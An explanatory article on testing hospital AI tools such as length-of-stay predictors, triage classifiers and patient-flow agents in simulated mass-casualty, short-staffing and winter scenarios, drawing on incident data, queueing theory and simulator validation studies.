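# Testing hospital AI tools on simulated mass-casualty, short-staffing and seasonal scenarios before deployment

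## Why is testing on past hospital records not enough?

Hospital AI tools may predict how a patient will fare, sort patients by urgency or decide who gets which bed. Developers typically check these tools against records of patients the hospital has already treated, most of whom came on ordinary days. Simulation testing tries out a tool in a computer model of a hospital before staff rely on it for real patients, which lets testers create unusual conditions. These include a mass-casualty incident, which sends a hospital more patients in need of urgent care than its usual resources can treat; a staffing dip, when fewer or less senior staff are on duty than usual; and a winter surge, when demand stays well above normal for weeks. Two or more of these can happen at the same time.

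### The tools

Most of the software is decision support, which gives staff a prediction, a ranking or a recommendation and lets them decide what to do with it. *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models* (Delos Reyes, Capurro and Geard, 2026) describes a typical example, models that predict length of stay in an emergency department. When a patient arrives, the model receives their age, vital signs, main complaints, other illnesses, number of past admissions and urgency level, and predicts whether they will still be there in four hours. Four hours is the national target in Australia and the UK, so a reliable prediction would help a department plan its beds.

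A triage classifier sorts patients by how urgently they need care. Some newer ones use large language models to question patients directly. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented but realistic case in which a 41-year-old woman tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a possible sign of bleeding around the brain. The tool does not ask about this and assigns her to routine follow-up.

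An AI agent takes a series of actions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) uses the word only for systems that act on an environment, by inspecting or changing it. In *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization*, Zhang, Hadfi and Ito (2026) designed one agent for each hospital department. At every step, the agent checks how full the department is, how long its queue is and whether waits have passed the limit. It then chooses how many of the incoming patients to admit, from all to none, and whether to call in extra staff to speed up treatment by 5, 10 or 15%. So far these agents have run only a simulated hospital, which Zhang and colleagues built from past patients' routes through a real one.

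Staffing software can be either decision support or an agent. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a prototype for a ward of 22 nurses that suggests changes to single shifts, such as giving a nurse the day off when the forecast shows too many people on the early shift. It is decision support because the planner accepts or declines each suggestion. The same software would be an agent if it had permission to change the roster itself.

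AI agents are still rare in clinical care. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents*, American hospital executives describe agents that sort IT requests, answer personnel questions and rebook appointments. The chief digital officer of Mass General Brigham said her organisation had not yet broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. Most hospitals can therefore still test clinical agents before deploying them.

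### The standard test

To test a prediction model, developers split their records into a training set, which the model learns from, and a smaller held-out test set. They then compare the model's predictions for the test set with the known outcomes, which the model was never given. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples. Delos Reyes and colleagues used a public collection of 425,087 emergency stays at one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. After cleaning the data, they trained on 80% and tested on 20%.

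The table shows how one of their models, a random forest (a method that pools the votes of many decision trees), performed on the held-out records. The counts are calculated from their published rates and rounded to 100 patients.

| | Stayed over 4 hours | Left within 4 hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged a long stay | 68 | 18 | 86 |
| Model did not flag | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

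Recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the tool flags, which is 68 of 74, or 92%. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, which is 68 of 86, or 79%. Low recall means missed patients, and low precision means false alarms.

The precision and recall figures need a baseline for comparison. A model that flagged every patient would have a recall of 100% here and a precision of 74%, because 74 in 100 patients stay long. Precision depends heavily on how common the outcome is. On a day when 87 in 100 patients overstay, flagging everyone would give a precision of 87%, even though the predictions are no better. A tool's precision can therefore rise while the hospital is getting into trouble, so the number of missed patients deserves at least as much attention.

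### Why the held-out set misses the bad days

A held-out test set contains new patients from the same hospital and, if the developers split the records at random, from the same days. Anything rare in the training records is just as rare in the test set.

The Boston department saw about 130 patients a day, so a single four-day incident during those nine years would have added about 520 stays. About 100 of them would have been in the held-out set of roughly 85,000. If the model had missed every long-staying patient among those 100, its overall recall would have dropped by less than a fifth of a percentage point, too little to change the published figure of 92%.

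Past records are even less likely to cover a combination of scenarios than a single one. If a hospital has a mass-casualty incident once every nine years on average, and every date is equally likely, two in seven incidents will fall on a weekend and one in four in the three months of winter. The hospital would wait about 126 years, on average, for one on a winter weekend.

Past records are a decent guide to weekends and winters on their own, since nine years of records contain hundreds of weekends, but only if testers score weekend patients separately instead of including them in one overall average. This is difficult with public data. Delos Reyes and colleagues point out that the widely used collections leave out much of the information about the state of the hospital, partly to protect the privacy of patients and staff.

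AI agents raise a further problem that more records would not solve. A record shows only what happened after the decision staff actually made. If an agent sends a patient to a different ward, the record can't show how that patient would have done there, or how the next patient would have done with one fewer bed available. In *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) mainly criticize current tests of language models in medicine for using fixed datasets and isolated cases, which leave out the knock-on effects of each decision.

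### How unusual conditions break a tool

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a tool and the data it receives in use. Drift is a shift that builds up over time. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, rated 49 studies of medical agents built on language models and found that about 98% had no working method for detecting or correcting drift.

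An emergency most obviously changes which patients arrive. Within an hour, an explosion or a bus crash brings injuries that a department may see only a few times a year, and a model has had little chance to learn from such patients. Test populations are often narrower than even the hospital's usual intake. Sivanathan and colleagues discuss a study in which AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system, interviewed 100 urgent-care patients after clinic staff had established that none needed emergency care. That precaution was sensible for an early study, but the results provide little evidence of how AMIE would perform in an emergency.

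The second kind of failure is harder to spot because it can occur even when the patients are like those the tool was trained on. Delos Reyes and colleagues showed this by running patients from their real test set through a simulated emergency department. Under normal conditions, the typical median stay was 5.8 hours, and 75% of patients stayed over four hours. With 20% more arrivals a day, the median rose to 9.1 hours and the share to 87%. The patients were no sicker, but they waited longer for beds and clinicians. The model received no information about queues, so it would give the same answer for the same patient whether the department was quiet or handling a disaster. Its recall also fell in the simulation.

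Finally, a correct prediction does no good if staff cannot act on it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) simulates 500 patients competing for 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. It keeps the accuracy of the risk prediction fixed, at a level where a patient who will deteriorate gets a higher score than one who will not about 85 times in 100. Any difference in benefit therefore comes from the rule that allocates the slots and beds. The experiment is conceptual and does not claim clinical realism, but the same problem is visible in the table above, where a tool that flags 86 patients in 100 would give little help to a nurse with three free beds.

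These failures call for different tests. A developer can test the effect of unfamiliar patients by changing the patient records in the test file, if suitable records exist. To test the effect of overload, the developer needs a model of the hospital, with beds and queues, because outcomes have to change with crowding. The model must also include the staff's other work to show whether they could have acted on a warning.

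### Scenarios, runs and simulators

A simulator is a computer model of a hospital that generates patients, queues and outcomes under conditions the tester sets. Many are discrete-event simulations, which jump from one event to the next (an arrival, a test result, a discharge) and track who is waiting for what. Others are agent-based models, in which each patient or staff member follows their own rules. These "agents" are simulated people, not AI agents. The simulated emergency department of Delos Reyes and colleagues is agent-based.

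A scenario is one specified set of conditions. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) simulates an intensive-care unit that receives 64 admission requests over either 72 or 24 hours, with either 16 or 64 beds and different levels of staffing. Each combination is a separate scenario. With 16 beds, patients waited roughly 48 to 57 hours for admission. With 64 beds and no additional staff, that wait disappeared, but patients then queued inside the unit for care. A scenario that specified beds but not staff would have missed that queue and made the problem look solved.

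A run is one random simulation of a scenario. Chance determines when each patient arrives and what is wrong with them, so two runs of the same scenario give different results. Delos Reyes and colleagues ran each of their scenarios 1,000 times. In the scenario with 20% more arrivals, the median stay was below 8.0 hours in a quarter of the runs and above 10.5 hours in another quarter, so someone who ran it only once could be reassured or alarmed by chance.

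Language models add randomness of their own. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model did not reliably repeat its answers, even on a structured protocol for disaster triage. In the paper's own experiments, language models chose between pairs of emergency-department layouts, and the choice depended largely on which option came first.

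Each simulation run depends on the tool being tested. For the length-of-stay model, the simulator generates patients, the model predicts how long each will stay, and the tester compares the predictions with the simulated stays. The predictions don't affect the simulated department. Testing an agent requires a simulator that responds to its actions. Luo and colleagues propose one with two linked parts, one that tracks beds, staff workload and equipment and another that simulates how each patient's illness progresses in response to treatment. *Asclepius* (2026), a paper on a clinical agent, uses this simulator for an emergency shift of several hours. Patients arrive at staggered times and can deteriorate past thresholds hidden from the agent, and test results come back after a delay. The agent works through a simulated hospital record system. A second language model then grades its diagnoses,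 critical actions, timeliness and decisions on where each patient should go next.

Simulated tests don't help if the simulator is wrong about what is being tested. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) says testers must validate a simulator for the specific question they are using it to answer. A model that reproduces waiting times well may be useless for predicting deaths.

### Drills and written cases

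Hospitals already rehearse disasters, and developers already test language models on invented patients. Neither exercise does the same job as a simulation test.

Language models are usually tested on written cases, which describe a patient, often with the full history neatly set out, and ask for a diagnosis or a decision. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public that shows how much the neatness matters. Three language models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the prepared text, but in fewer than 34.5% when ordinary people described the same problems in their own words. The paper is an opinion piece, and several of its authors work at a company, Atman Labs, but that comparison does not depend on their argument. Written cases are also weak tests of overload, because a case can describe a full department, but the model's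 answer doesn't leave fewer beds for other patients, and the next case starts afresh.

A staff drill is better than a simulator for learning whether a tired nurse notices an alert, because it involves real people in a real hospital, with all the confusion that brings. But drills take staff away from patients, and a hospital can hold only a limited number, each testing one scenario once. A simulator can repeat a scenario a thousand times overnight, then run it again with a different number of doctors, although its simulated staff behave only as its builders programmed them to.

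The virtual-reality simulators that medical schools use to train and examine people can also be used to test AI. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes a test in which Google's language model Gemini Pro 2.5 took the clinician's role in one such simulator, BodyInteract.

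## What changes in a hospital in a mass-casualty incident, at a weekend and in winter?

Anyone writing a scenario needs to know how many patients come each hour, how badly hurt they are, who is on duty and what runs out first. Two hospitals have given unusually detailed accounts of mass-casualty incidents. Soroka University Medical Center in southern Israel treated casualties of the Hamas attack on 7 October 2023. Sunrise Hospital in Las Vegas took in about 200 people after a gunman fired on a music festival on 1 October 2017.

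### How fast patients arrive

Gozlan, Abuhasira and colleagues (2024), in *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, counted 673 casualties at Soroka in 24 hours. The attack began at 6:30 in the morning, and only 12 casualties had arrived when the hospital declared a mass-casualty incident at 8:00. The busiest hours were from 9:00 to 16:00, and arrivals peaked at 83 an hour just after noon. A scenario that spread the 673 casualties evenly over the day would have only 28 arrivals an hour, about a third of the actual peak.

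Las Vegas was much faster. The first patient reached Sunrise by private car 20 minutes after the shooting began, and the emergency department's medical director said in ACEP Now's *Emergency Physician and Victim Share Experiences from Las Vegas Mass Shooting* (2018) that staff saw all 215 patients within about 90 minutes. In Axios' *Inside the ER on the night of the Las Vegas shooting* (2017), the doctor in charge that night put the rate at about 30 patients an hour over a little more than seven hours. That is the rate at which doctors decided where patients should go next, while patients arrived at roughly 140 an hour. CNN (2017) reported that the 45-bed department was at more than four times its capacity within 90 minutes, which fits the higher arrival rate. A tester who used 30 an hour as the arrival rate would leave most of the queue out of the simulation.

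Most incidents are far smaller. Gozlan and colleagues cite a count of 373 incidents in Europe between 2000 and 2018, in which the median number of casualties was 11 for explosions and 9 for shootings. A few very large incidents raise the average to about 40. After the 2019 El Paso shooting, the city's main trauma centre received 14 victims within 34 minutes, according to *Report on the El Paso Mass Casualty Incident Hospital Response*.

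The pattern also depends on the type of incident. *Strategies for Improved Hospital Response to Mass Casualty Incidents* (TariVerdi, Miller-Hooks and Kirsch, 2018) simulated a typical American city hospital with 200 general ward beds and 45 emergency beds. In a pandemic, demand builds up steadily or exponentially. After a sudden incident, patients arrive in two waves, which planners call a dual wave. In the model, groups of lightly hurt people arrive 15 to 30 minutes after the start and groups of critical patients at 30 to 60 minutes. About 90% of the casualties walk in, and the hospital's ordinary arrivals fall by a quarter. The table shows the simulated levels of demand and what failed while the hospital kept to its normal routines.

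| Type of demand | Patients | What gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary busy day | 200 a day, with morning and afternoon peaks | (baseline) |
| Flu season or pandemic | 250 or 300 a day for a week | Room for the least urgent, many of whom left unseen or went to other hospitals |
| Small incident | 10 or 20 extra critical patients, once | Operating rooms: with 10 patients, the wait rose from under 5 minutes to 100 |
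| Large incident | 100 extra patients in a dual wave | The main entrance, which quickly became blocked |

The large incident caused shorter waits for surgery than the small ones. TariVerdi and colleagues suggest this was because its critical patients were more spread out in time. Congestion at the entrance may also have contributed, since patients held up there had not yet joined the queue for surgery.

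These patterns are assumptions drawn from planning guidance, published data and interviews with hospital staff. The dual wave does not fit every incident. Soroka's peak came about six hours after the attack began, because the fighting continued in dozens of places. *Evaluating emergency response at a hospital near the Gaza border* (Levi, Givaty and colleagues, 2024) found that arrivals at Barzilai, the other main receiving hospital that day, followed rocket alerts by 30 to 60 minutes. Arrivals there surged in the morning, in the evening and at about three the next morning.

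### Who arrives, and how

Half of Soroka's casualties went straight home from the emergency department. About 15% had major trauma, meaning a score above 15 out of 75 for overall injury, and triage staff sent 18% to the room for the critically injured. Another 13% came with anxiety. In El Paso, by contrast, ten of the 14 patients at the main trauma centre needed the highest level of trauma response. *A systematic review of hemorrhage and vascular injuries* reports that 20% of patients went immediately to surgery in the 1989 mass shooting in Louisville, compared with 63% in the 2015 shootings in Paris.

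Because real incidents differ this much, the assumed mix of injuries matters a great deal, and TariVerdi and colleagues give two. Their summary of assumptions has 50% of casualties lightly injured and 20% critical, while their list of model inputs has 20% lightly injured and 50% critical. The number of critical patients in a test would therefore depend on which table the tester copied. The critical share at Soroka was close to 20%, but at El Paso it was above 50%.

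Two hospitals can also receive quite different patients from the same incident. Nerlander, Abu Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Care Needs in an Asymmetric Conflict*, found that 27% of casualties at Barzilai hospital were dead on arrival, compared with 1.6% at Soroka, which is farther from the fighting. They suggest that people driving the most badly wounded chose the nearer hospital.

Many casualties reach hospital without an ambulance. At Barzilai, in Israel, 68% came by private vehicle, by public transport or on foot, and 24% by ambulance. Gunfire had kept ambulances out of many areas. In Las Vegas, ambulances carried fewer than 20% of victims, according to ASPR, the emergency-preparedness office of the US health department. But after the San Bernardino shooting of 2015, the ambulance service brought in 21 of 22 patients, according to *The San Bernardino, California, Terror Attack*.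 *Oslo government district bombing and Utøya island shooting July 22, 2011* reports that every seriously injured victim of the Oslo bomb came by ambulance.

Victims who travel by private car matter to a scenario because no dispatcher decides which hospital they go to. After the Las Vegas shooting, Sunrise Hospital treated 199 victims while the city's only top-level trauma centre treated 104, according to *Lack of communication failed to send some Las Vegas shooting victims* (Becker's Hospital Review, citing The Arizona Republic). At about 1:45 a.m., Sunrise ran out of type O-negative blood, which doctors can give to anyone, while nine trauma bays and three operating rooms were free elsewhere.

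### What runs out first

Sunrise ran short of equipment as well as blood. Its medical director told ACEP Now that the hospital ran out of chest tubes, laryngoscopes (used to place breathing tubes) and, at one point, ventilators, so two patients had to share one. Sunrise borrowed equipment and blood from its sister hospitals within minutes. A simulator that tracks only beds and doctors would have missed these shortages.

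At Soroka, staff gave 254 units of red blood cells in one day. The hospital normally uses 30 to 60 a day and keeps 150 to 200 in stock, so it depended on resupply. The emergency department's only CT scanner was heavily used, so staff also used two others, one of which is normally used to plan radiotherapy. They doubled the trauma room's six places and discharged 167 inpatients, about a quarter of the total. A hospital's capacity therefore keeps changing during an incident, and staff start changing it early. When an airliner crashed at San Francisco in 2013, Stanford Hospital cleared 15 of the 20 patients in its emergency department before the first victim arrived (Coppa, 2018, *Preparing for the worst*).

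Accounts like these show what ran short but not the hospital's surge capacity, which is the number of casualties it can treat without any preventable death or complication. Lennquist Montán, Örtenwall and colleagues (2022), in *A method for detailed determination of hospital surge capacity*, measured this in six tests at three Swedish hospitals, using casualty cards. Each card represents a patient from a real incident and shows vital signs that change with time and treatment. Staff move the cards between magnetic boards that represent the hospital's rooms. Every treatment takes as long as it would in reality and ties up the same staff and supplies. Other cards and symbols represent the patients already in the hospital and the staff on duty at that hour. Supervisors know which treatments each patient needs and by when, so they can count the deaths that quicker care would have prevented.

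In all three hospitals, trauma teams in the emergency department ran out first. One of the hospitals could field 16 teams because its neighbours lent it staff. Ambulances shuttled to and from the scene, so the severely injured arrived in waves. The first wave exceeded the teams' capacity 40 minutes after the incident, and the second caused preventable deaths. The hospital stopped accepting new casualties for half an hour while it cleared its trauma rooms, but a third wave overwhelmed it again after it reopened. Intensive care was the last to reach its limit in every test. There were enough operating rooms because the demand for surgery came later, which gave staff time to cancel planned operations or call colleagues in. Ward beds never ran short.

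Other testers can use the order in which shortages appeared, but not the actual capacities, which Swedish security rules keep secret. All three hospitals had good surgical capacity, so Lennquist Montán and colleagues expect smaller hospitals to run out of operating rooms too. Surgical supplies also ran low in the tests. Staff solved this on paper by borrowing, which worked in practice at Sunrise, but the researchers doubt that it always would.

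### Nights and weekends

The 7 October 2023 attack happened on a Saturday that was also a holiday, and the Las Vegas shooting happened on a Sunday night. On the day of the October attack, 360 of Soroka's 900 doctors were in the hospital, 95% more than on a normal Saturday. This implies that normal Saturday staffing is only about 185 doctors, or one in five.

Other hospitals began with even fewer. ASPR TRACIE's *The Role of Non-Trauma Hospitals in No-Notice Incidents* describes a Las Vegas hospital that rarely treated trauma but received more than 100 patients from the shooting. It had two emergency doctors and two other clinicians on duty when the surge began, and 29 more came in to help. *A review of the response and the emergency medical team (EMT) deployment* reports that after a fuel tanker exploded in Freetown, Sierra Leone, three doctors and eight nurses in one emergency department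 faced 82 severely injured patients on the first night.

At night or at a weekend, the response depends mainly on how quickly off-duty staff arrive. In the Swedish tests, most could reach the hospital within half an hour to an hour, and only the emergency department did noticeably worse outside office hours. Call-ins can go wrong in real incidents, as in Las Vegas, where police roadblocks delayed some staff, according to Relias Media's *How Las Vegas Hospitals Responded to Nation’s Deadliest Mass Shooting*. After the Pittsburgh synagogue shooting, a hospital sent more than 10,000 staff the code for a gunman inside the building, and some off-duty clinicians were unsure whether it was safe to come, according to *Tree of Life Synagogue Shooting in Pittsburgh*.

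Night has mixed effects on a hospital's response. No operations are scheduled, so operating rooms are free. TariVerdi and colleagues simulated incidents at noon and near midnight, and expected 2.7 deaths a day for noon and 0.67 for midnight. Staribacher, Rauner and Niessner (2023), in *Hospital Resource Planning for Mass Casualty Incidents*, found a less reassuring result when they simulated a 450-bed hospital in Vienna at ten in the evening with its smallest night staff. The hospital's disaster plan calls for it to take 5 severely, 20 moderately and 50 slightly injured patients. The severely injured might have to wait more than two hours for life-saving surgery, which is when deaths from bleeding become most common. Adding staff or equipment did not solve the problem.

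Researchers have long disagreed about ordinary weekends. In *Increased mortality associated with weekend hospital admission*, Freemantle and colleagues (2015) studied a year of admissions to English hospitals. After adjustment for differences such as age and diagnosis, patients admitted on a Saturday had a 10% higher risk of dying within 30 days than those admitted on a Wednesday, and patients admitted on a Sunday had a 15% higher risk. The researchers warned readers not to assume that better care would have prevented these extra deaths.

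Fewer senior doctors work at weekends, but this may not be the main cause of the rise in weekend deaths. Aldridge and colleagues (2016), in *Weekend specialist intensity and admission mortality in acute hospital trusts in England*, surveyed senior doctors at 115 trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals. Of those who replied, 42% were caring for emergency admissions on a Wednesday and 11% on a Sunday. The Sunday doctors worked longer, so specialist hours per emergency admission fell by only about half. The trusts with the largest Sunday shortfall didn't have the largest rise in weekend deaths. This evidence isn't decisive, because nearly every trust had a large shortfall and the comparison therefore can't show what full Sunday staffing would achieve.

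The rival explanation is that weekend patients are sicker in ways that the usual adjustments miss. In *Mortality risks associated with emergency admissions during weekends and public holidays*, Walker and colleagues (2017) found that blood test results from four hospitals in and around Oxford accounted for about a third of the extra risk of death on Saturdays and half of it on Sundays. How busy the hospitals were made no clear difference. In *Higher mortality rates amongst emergency patients admitted to hospital at weekends reflect a lower probability of admission*, Meacock and colleagues (2017) found no excess deaths at weekends when they counted everyone who came to English emergency departments, including those sent home. Hospitals admitted a smaller share of patients at weekends, and those they admitted were sicker on average.

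Sicker patients probably explain a good part of the weekend effect, and staffing may explain some of the rest. A weekend scenario that removes half the senior doctors but keeps Wednesday's patients reproduces only the difference in staffing.

### Winter and the ordinary week

Demand follows regular patterns even when nothing unusual happens. Monday is usually the busiest day in English emergency departments, and arrivals climb steeply through the morning. Winter changes the mix of patients more than the number. More are old people with chest infections who need a bed, often for days, so wards fill and patients wait in the emergency department for a space.

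The infections that bring more patients to hospital in winter also keep staff at home. On 2 January 2022, according to NHS England, 39,142 hospital staff were absent because of Covid-19, more than three times as many as a month earlier. Over the same weeks, the number of Covid patients in English hospitals more than doubled. A simulator that draws patient demand and staff absence independently will rarely produce a week when both are this high.

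Average waiting times can also fail to show that a hospital is struggling with a seasonal surge. When TariVerdi and colleagues added 50 or 100 patients a day to their simulated hospital, the average wait barely changed, but many more patients left without treatment or went elsewhere, and the most severely ill waited much longer for intensive care or an MRI scan.

Patients who wait a long time for a bed die more often. *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department and all-cause 30-day mortality* (Jones and colleagues, 2022) covered more than five million admissions in England. The study estimated one extra death for every 82 patients who moved to a ward six to eight hours after arrival. Hospitals do not choose at random who waits, so differences between patients may explain some of these deaths. The finding is still a reason to make outcomes in a simulator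 worsen as waits get longer.

### What happens to the record

An AI tool receives none of this directly. It works from the patient record, which also changes under pressure.

Patients' identities are often the first information missing. Of about 200 patients at Sunrise, 92 had no identification, according to University of Rochester Medical Center's *A Day Like No Other* (2018). Craig, Mello and Sun (2017) reported that staff gave out names at random because they had no time to register anyone. A hospital can't look up past admissions, medicines or allergies without knowing who the patient is. Delos Reyes and colleagues' length-of-stay model uses the number of past admissions, so it would have lacked that input for nearly half of the Sunrise patients. At Soroka, ten patients were still unidentified when Gozlan and colleagues wrote their paper a year later.

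Staff complete patient records late in a mass-casualty incident. Soroka's staff wrote mostly on paper during the attack and entered the information into the electronic record afterwards. They found the official emergency forms cumbersome and did not use them consistently. Nobody recorded at the time how each patient had travelled, and Gozlan and colleagues worked out the injury scores later from the finished records. A test file made from the completed record would therefore give a tool information that it could not have had while the patient was in the emergency department.

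Some details are never recorded, often those of the worst cases. Barzilai has no record of the age or cause of injury of the 80 people who were dead on arrival. Even the number of patients is uncertain. Levi and colleagues report 232 at Barzilai in roughly the first 24 hours. Nerlander and colleagues include 301 up to midnight and cite 323 for the full day, while *Managing a Mega Mass Casualty Event* gives more than 420. Differences in who counts as a casualty may explain part of the gap, but a tester who wants to reproduce that day has to choose one of these figures.

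Hospitals also test patients differently. Hospitals in the Swedish exercises rationed laboratory tests, and too many CT scans caused unacceptable queues. The Vienna hospital's plan allows doctors to replace CT scans with quicker X-rays or ultrasound for some patients. A badly injured patient's record may therefore contain fewer test results than a much healthier patient's record from a quiet day.

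Prediction models can learn from the ordering of a test as well as from its result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, examined 272 common laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered one was associated with the patient's chance of surviving three years. They could compare timing with results for 174 tests, and for 118 of these (68%), the time of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

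The timing of a blood test probably reflects a doctor's judgement. A test at three in the morning usually means that somebody was worried about the patient, and no test usually means that nobody was. In a mass-casualty incident, a test may be missing only because the laboratory was full, and a model that has learned the usual pattern would then underestimate how sick the patient is. The model would overestimate it if a test was ordered at three in the morning only because the patient had finally reached the front of the queue.

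## How is a simulated hospital built and checked?

The simplest simulated hospital is a single queue. Suppose an emergency department has five clinicians who each treat an average of 2.5 patients an hour, so together they can treat 12.5. Patients arrive at random and independently of one another, at a constant average rate. Treatment times average 24 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, so most are shorter than average and a few are much longer, with about one patient in 12 taking more than an hour. Clinicians see patients in order of arrival, any clinician can treat any patient, and nobody leaves before being treated.

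These assumptions are simple enough for an exact formula. The mean wait for treatment, in hours, is

W = C / (sμ − λ)

where s is the number of clinicians, μ the number of patients each treats an hour, λ the number of arrivals an hour, and C the probability that a new patient finds every clinician busy. (C comes from a standard result called the Erlang C formula.) At 10 arrivals an hour, C is 55% and the clinicians could treat 2.5 more patients an hour than arrive, so the mean wait is 0.55 / 2.5 = 0.22 hours, or 13 minutes.

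| Clinicians | Arrivals an hour | Share of clinicians' time in use | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 80% | 13 minutes |
| 5 | 11 | 88% | 29 minutes |
| 5 | 12 | 96% | 108 minutes |
| 4 | 10 | 100% | The queue never settles |

With 20% more arrivals, the wait is eight times as long, because spare capacity shrinks from 2.5 patients an hour to 0.5. With four clinicians, capacity exactly equals the original arrival rate, so the department can never make up the time lost when a clinician is idle, and the queue tends to keep growing.

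The waits in the table are long-run averages. At 12 arrivals an hour, a queue that starts empty would take days to reach the 108-minute average, so the formula can't predict waits during a four-hour surge. It also doesn't account for urgent patients who go first, or for patients who need a scan as well as a doctor. Boyle and Bean (2024) note that most research on emergency-department queues uses simulation instead of formulas because real departments behave in complex and random ways.

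### Types of simulator

To build a discrete-event simulation, researchers specify the types of patient, how often each type arrives and how long each step of care takes. The program then calculates the resulting queues. *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (Cheng, Argon and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation built from a year of visits to a large emergency department in North Carolina. The simulation has 20 types of patient, defined by urgency, age group and whether they will need admission. Arrival rates vary by hour and day of the week, and the number of open beds changes during the day.

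Cheng and colleagues used this simulator to test software that requests ward beds before doctors have decided whom to admit. They trained and tuned the software in a second, simpler simulator, mainly because it ran faster. Testing in a different simulator is also a sensible precaution, since software can learn the quirks of the one it trains in. The protection is only partial because both simulators are modelled on the same department.

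Agent-based models can give simulated staff their own decision rules. *From Coordination to Personalization* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) simulated doctors and nurses who judge whether they are competent to do a task before they accept it. When the rules put safety first, staff made fewer errors than under first come, first served, but patients waited longer. Lygizou and Kalles also reviewed earlier work and found that discrete-event simulations often leave out this kind of individual behaviour.

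System dynamics models, a third type, track totals, such as the number of people in each part of the hospital. They can show feedback loops, such as those between staff stress and patient care. But they don't usually follow individual patients, so they can't supply the patient records that a prediction tool needs as input. In a newer type, language models play the staff and patients. Wu, Ledingham and colleagues have built a simulation of this type for an emergency department.

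### Building a department from patient records

Delos Reyes and colleagues call their Boston simulator agent-based, but it models only patients as individuals. It represents clinicians, beds and imaging machines as counts. The program advances in small time steps, and at each step it generates new patients at random according to a set hourly rate.

The program gives each new patient a medical record copied from a real one. It first picks a combination of urgency level and destination (home, a ward or intensive care), choosing each combination as often as it occurs in the test set. It then picks a random patient with that combination from the test set, and may pick the same patient again later. The copy includes all the patient data that the length-of-stay model uses, along with the sequence of steps in the patient's care and how long each took.

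The destination matters because the urgency level a nurse assigns at arrival doesn't reliably predict how much care a patient will use. Delos Reyes, Capurro and Geard (2024), in *Modelling patient trajectories in emergency department simulations using retrospective patient cohorts*, found that simulations reproduced real lengths of stay more accurately when they combined urgency with information known only at discharge than when they used urgency alone. The combined simulations also gave more plausible estimates of how stays would lengthen under stress.

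The copied times include waiting as well as care, because the Boston data show only when staff recorded each step. Leaving the waiting in would make simulated patients wait twice, once in the copied times and again in the simulated queue. The builders therefore calculated the median gap between each pair of consecutive steps and the typical deviation from that median. They treated any gap more than about 4.4 deviations above the median as partly waiting and shortened it to that limit.

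For example, if the median gap between two steps is 40 minutes and the typical deviation is 10, the limit is 84 minutes. A gap of 150 minutes is cut to 84, while a gap of 80 minutes stays the same, even if half of it was waiting. If a patient's care really took 150 minutes, the simulator leaves out more than an hour of staff work. Delos Reyes and colleagues acknowledge that long gaps may not always contain waiting. They chose the method through calibration experiments, in which builders adjust a model until it fits the data.

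Next, the program gives free beds to the most urgent patients. These patients go through their steps of care, waiting whenever the clinicians or machines they need are busy. When a patient leaves, the program adds up the treatment and waiting times to get the length of stay. Nobody sets this figure in advance, so it can rise when the department fills up.

Delos Reyes and colleagues sum up the method in a formula:

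D_syn = g(D_test; θ)

The simulator, g, produces a synthetic test set, D_syn. It contains the same kinds of patient as the real test set, D_test, but their lengths of stay depend on the simulator's settings, θ. These settings are the arrival rate, the numbers of beds, clinicians and imaging machines, and the way the department works.

To simulate a mass-casualty incident, Delos Reyes and colleagues changed only θ. Their incidents therefore bring in more of Boston's usual patients, with no blast injuries and no missing names or test results. The program picks patients regardless of the date, so a simulated January has the year's average mix of patients, without the extra chest infections of winter. To include these features, a tester would also have to change D_test.

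### Checking the model against ordinary days

Delos Reyes and colleagues first ran the simulator under normal conditions and compared the results with the real test set. The median stay was 5.81 hours in the simulator and 5.85 hours in the test set, a difference of about two minutes.

Two sets of stays can have the same median and still differ, so they also calculated the Wasserstein distance. For two lists of equal length, this means sorting each from shortest to longest, pairing them off and averaging the gaps. If three real patients stayed 2, 5 and 11 hours and three simulated ones stayed 3, 5 and 9, the medians are the same but the gaps are 1, 0 and 2 hours, so the distance is 1 hour. For the Boston model it was 0.59 hours, or about 35 minutes, which is a good match for stays of nearly six hours, although not as close as the medians suggest. The fit was worst for the least urgent patients,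 with a distance of 1.42 hours and a real median stay of about two hours.

Interval coverage tests the model patient by patient. Each real patient appears in many runs with a different simulated length of stay in each, which gives a range for that patient. The real stay fell inside this range for 79% of patients, and the median width of the range was 1.85 hours. The width matters because a model can achieve high coverage just by producing wide ranges.

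For patients at the second-highest level of urgency, interval coverage was only 63%, and the typical range was about 40 minutes wide. These patients get beds quickly in the simulator, which is probably why their stays vary so little from run to run. The model therefore understates uncertainty most for a group that matters a great deal in an emergency.

Delos Reyes and colleagues also ran their prediction models on the simulated patients. The random forest had a recall of 91%, compared with 92% on the real test set. This is the most useful check for testing a tool because it shows that the simulator does not noticeably change the tool's score under normal conditions, so if recall falls in a simulated surge, the surge is the likely reason.

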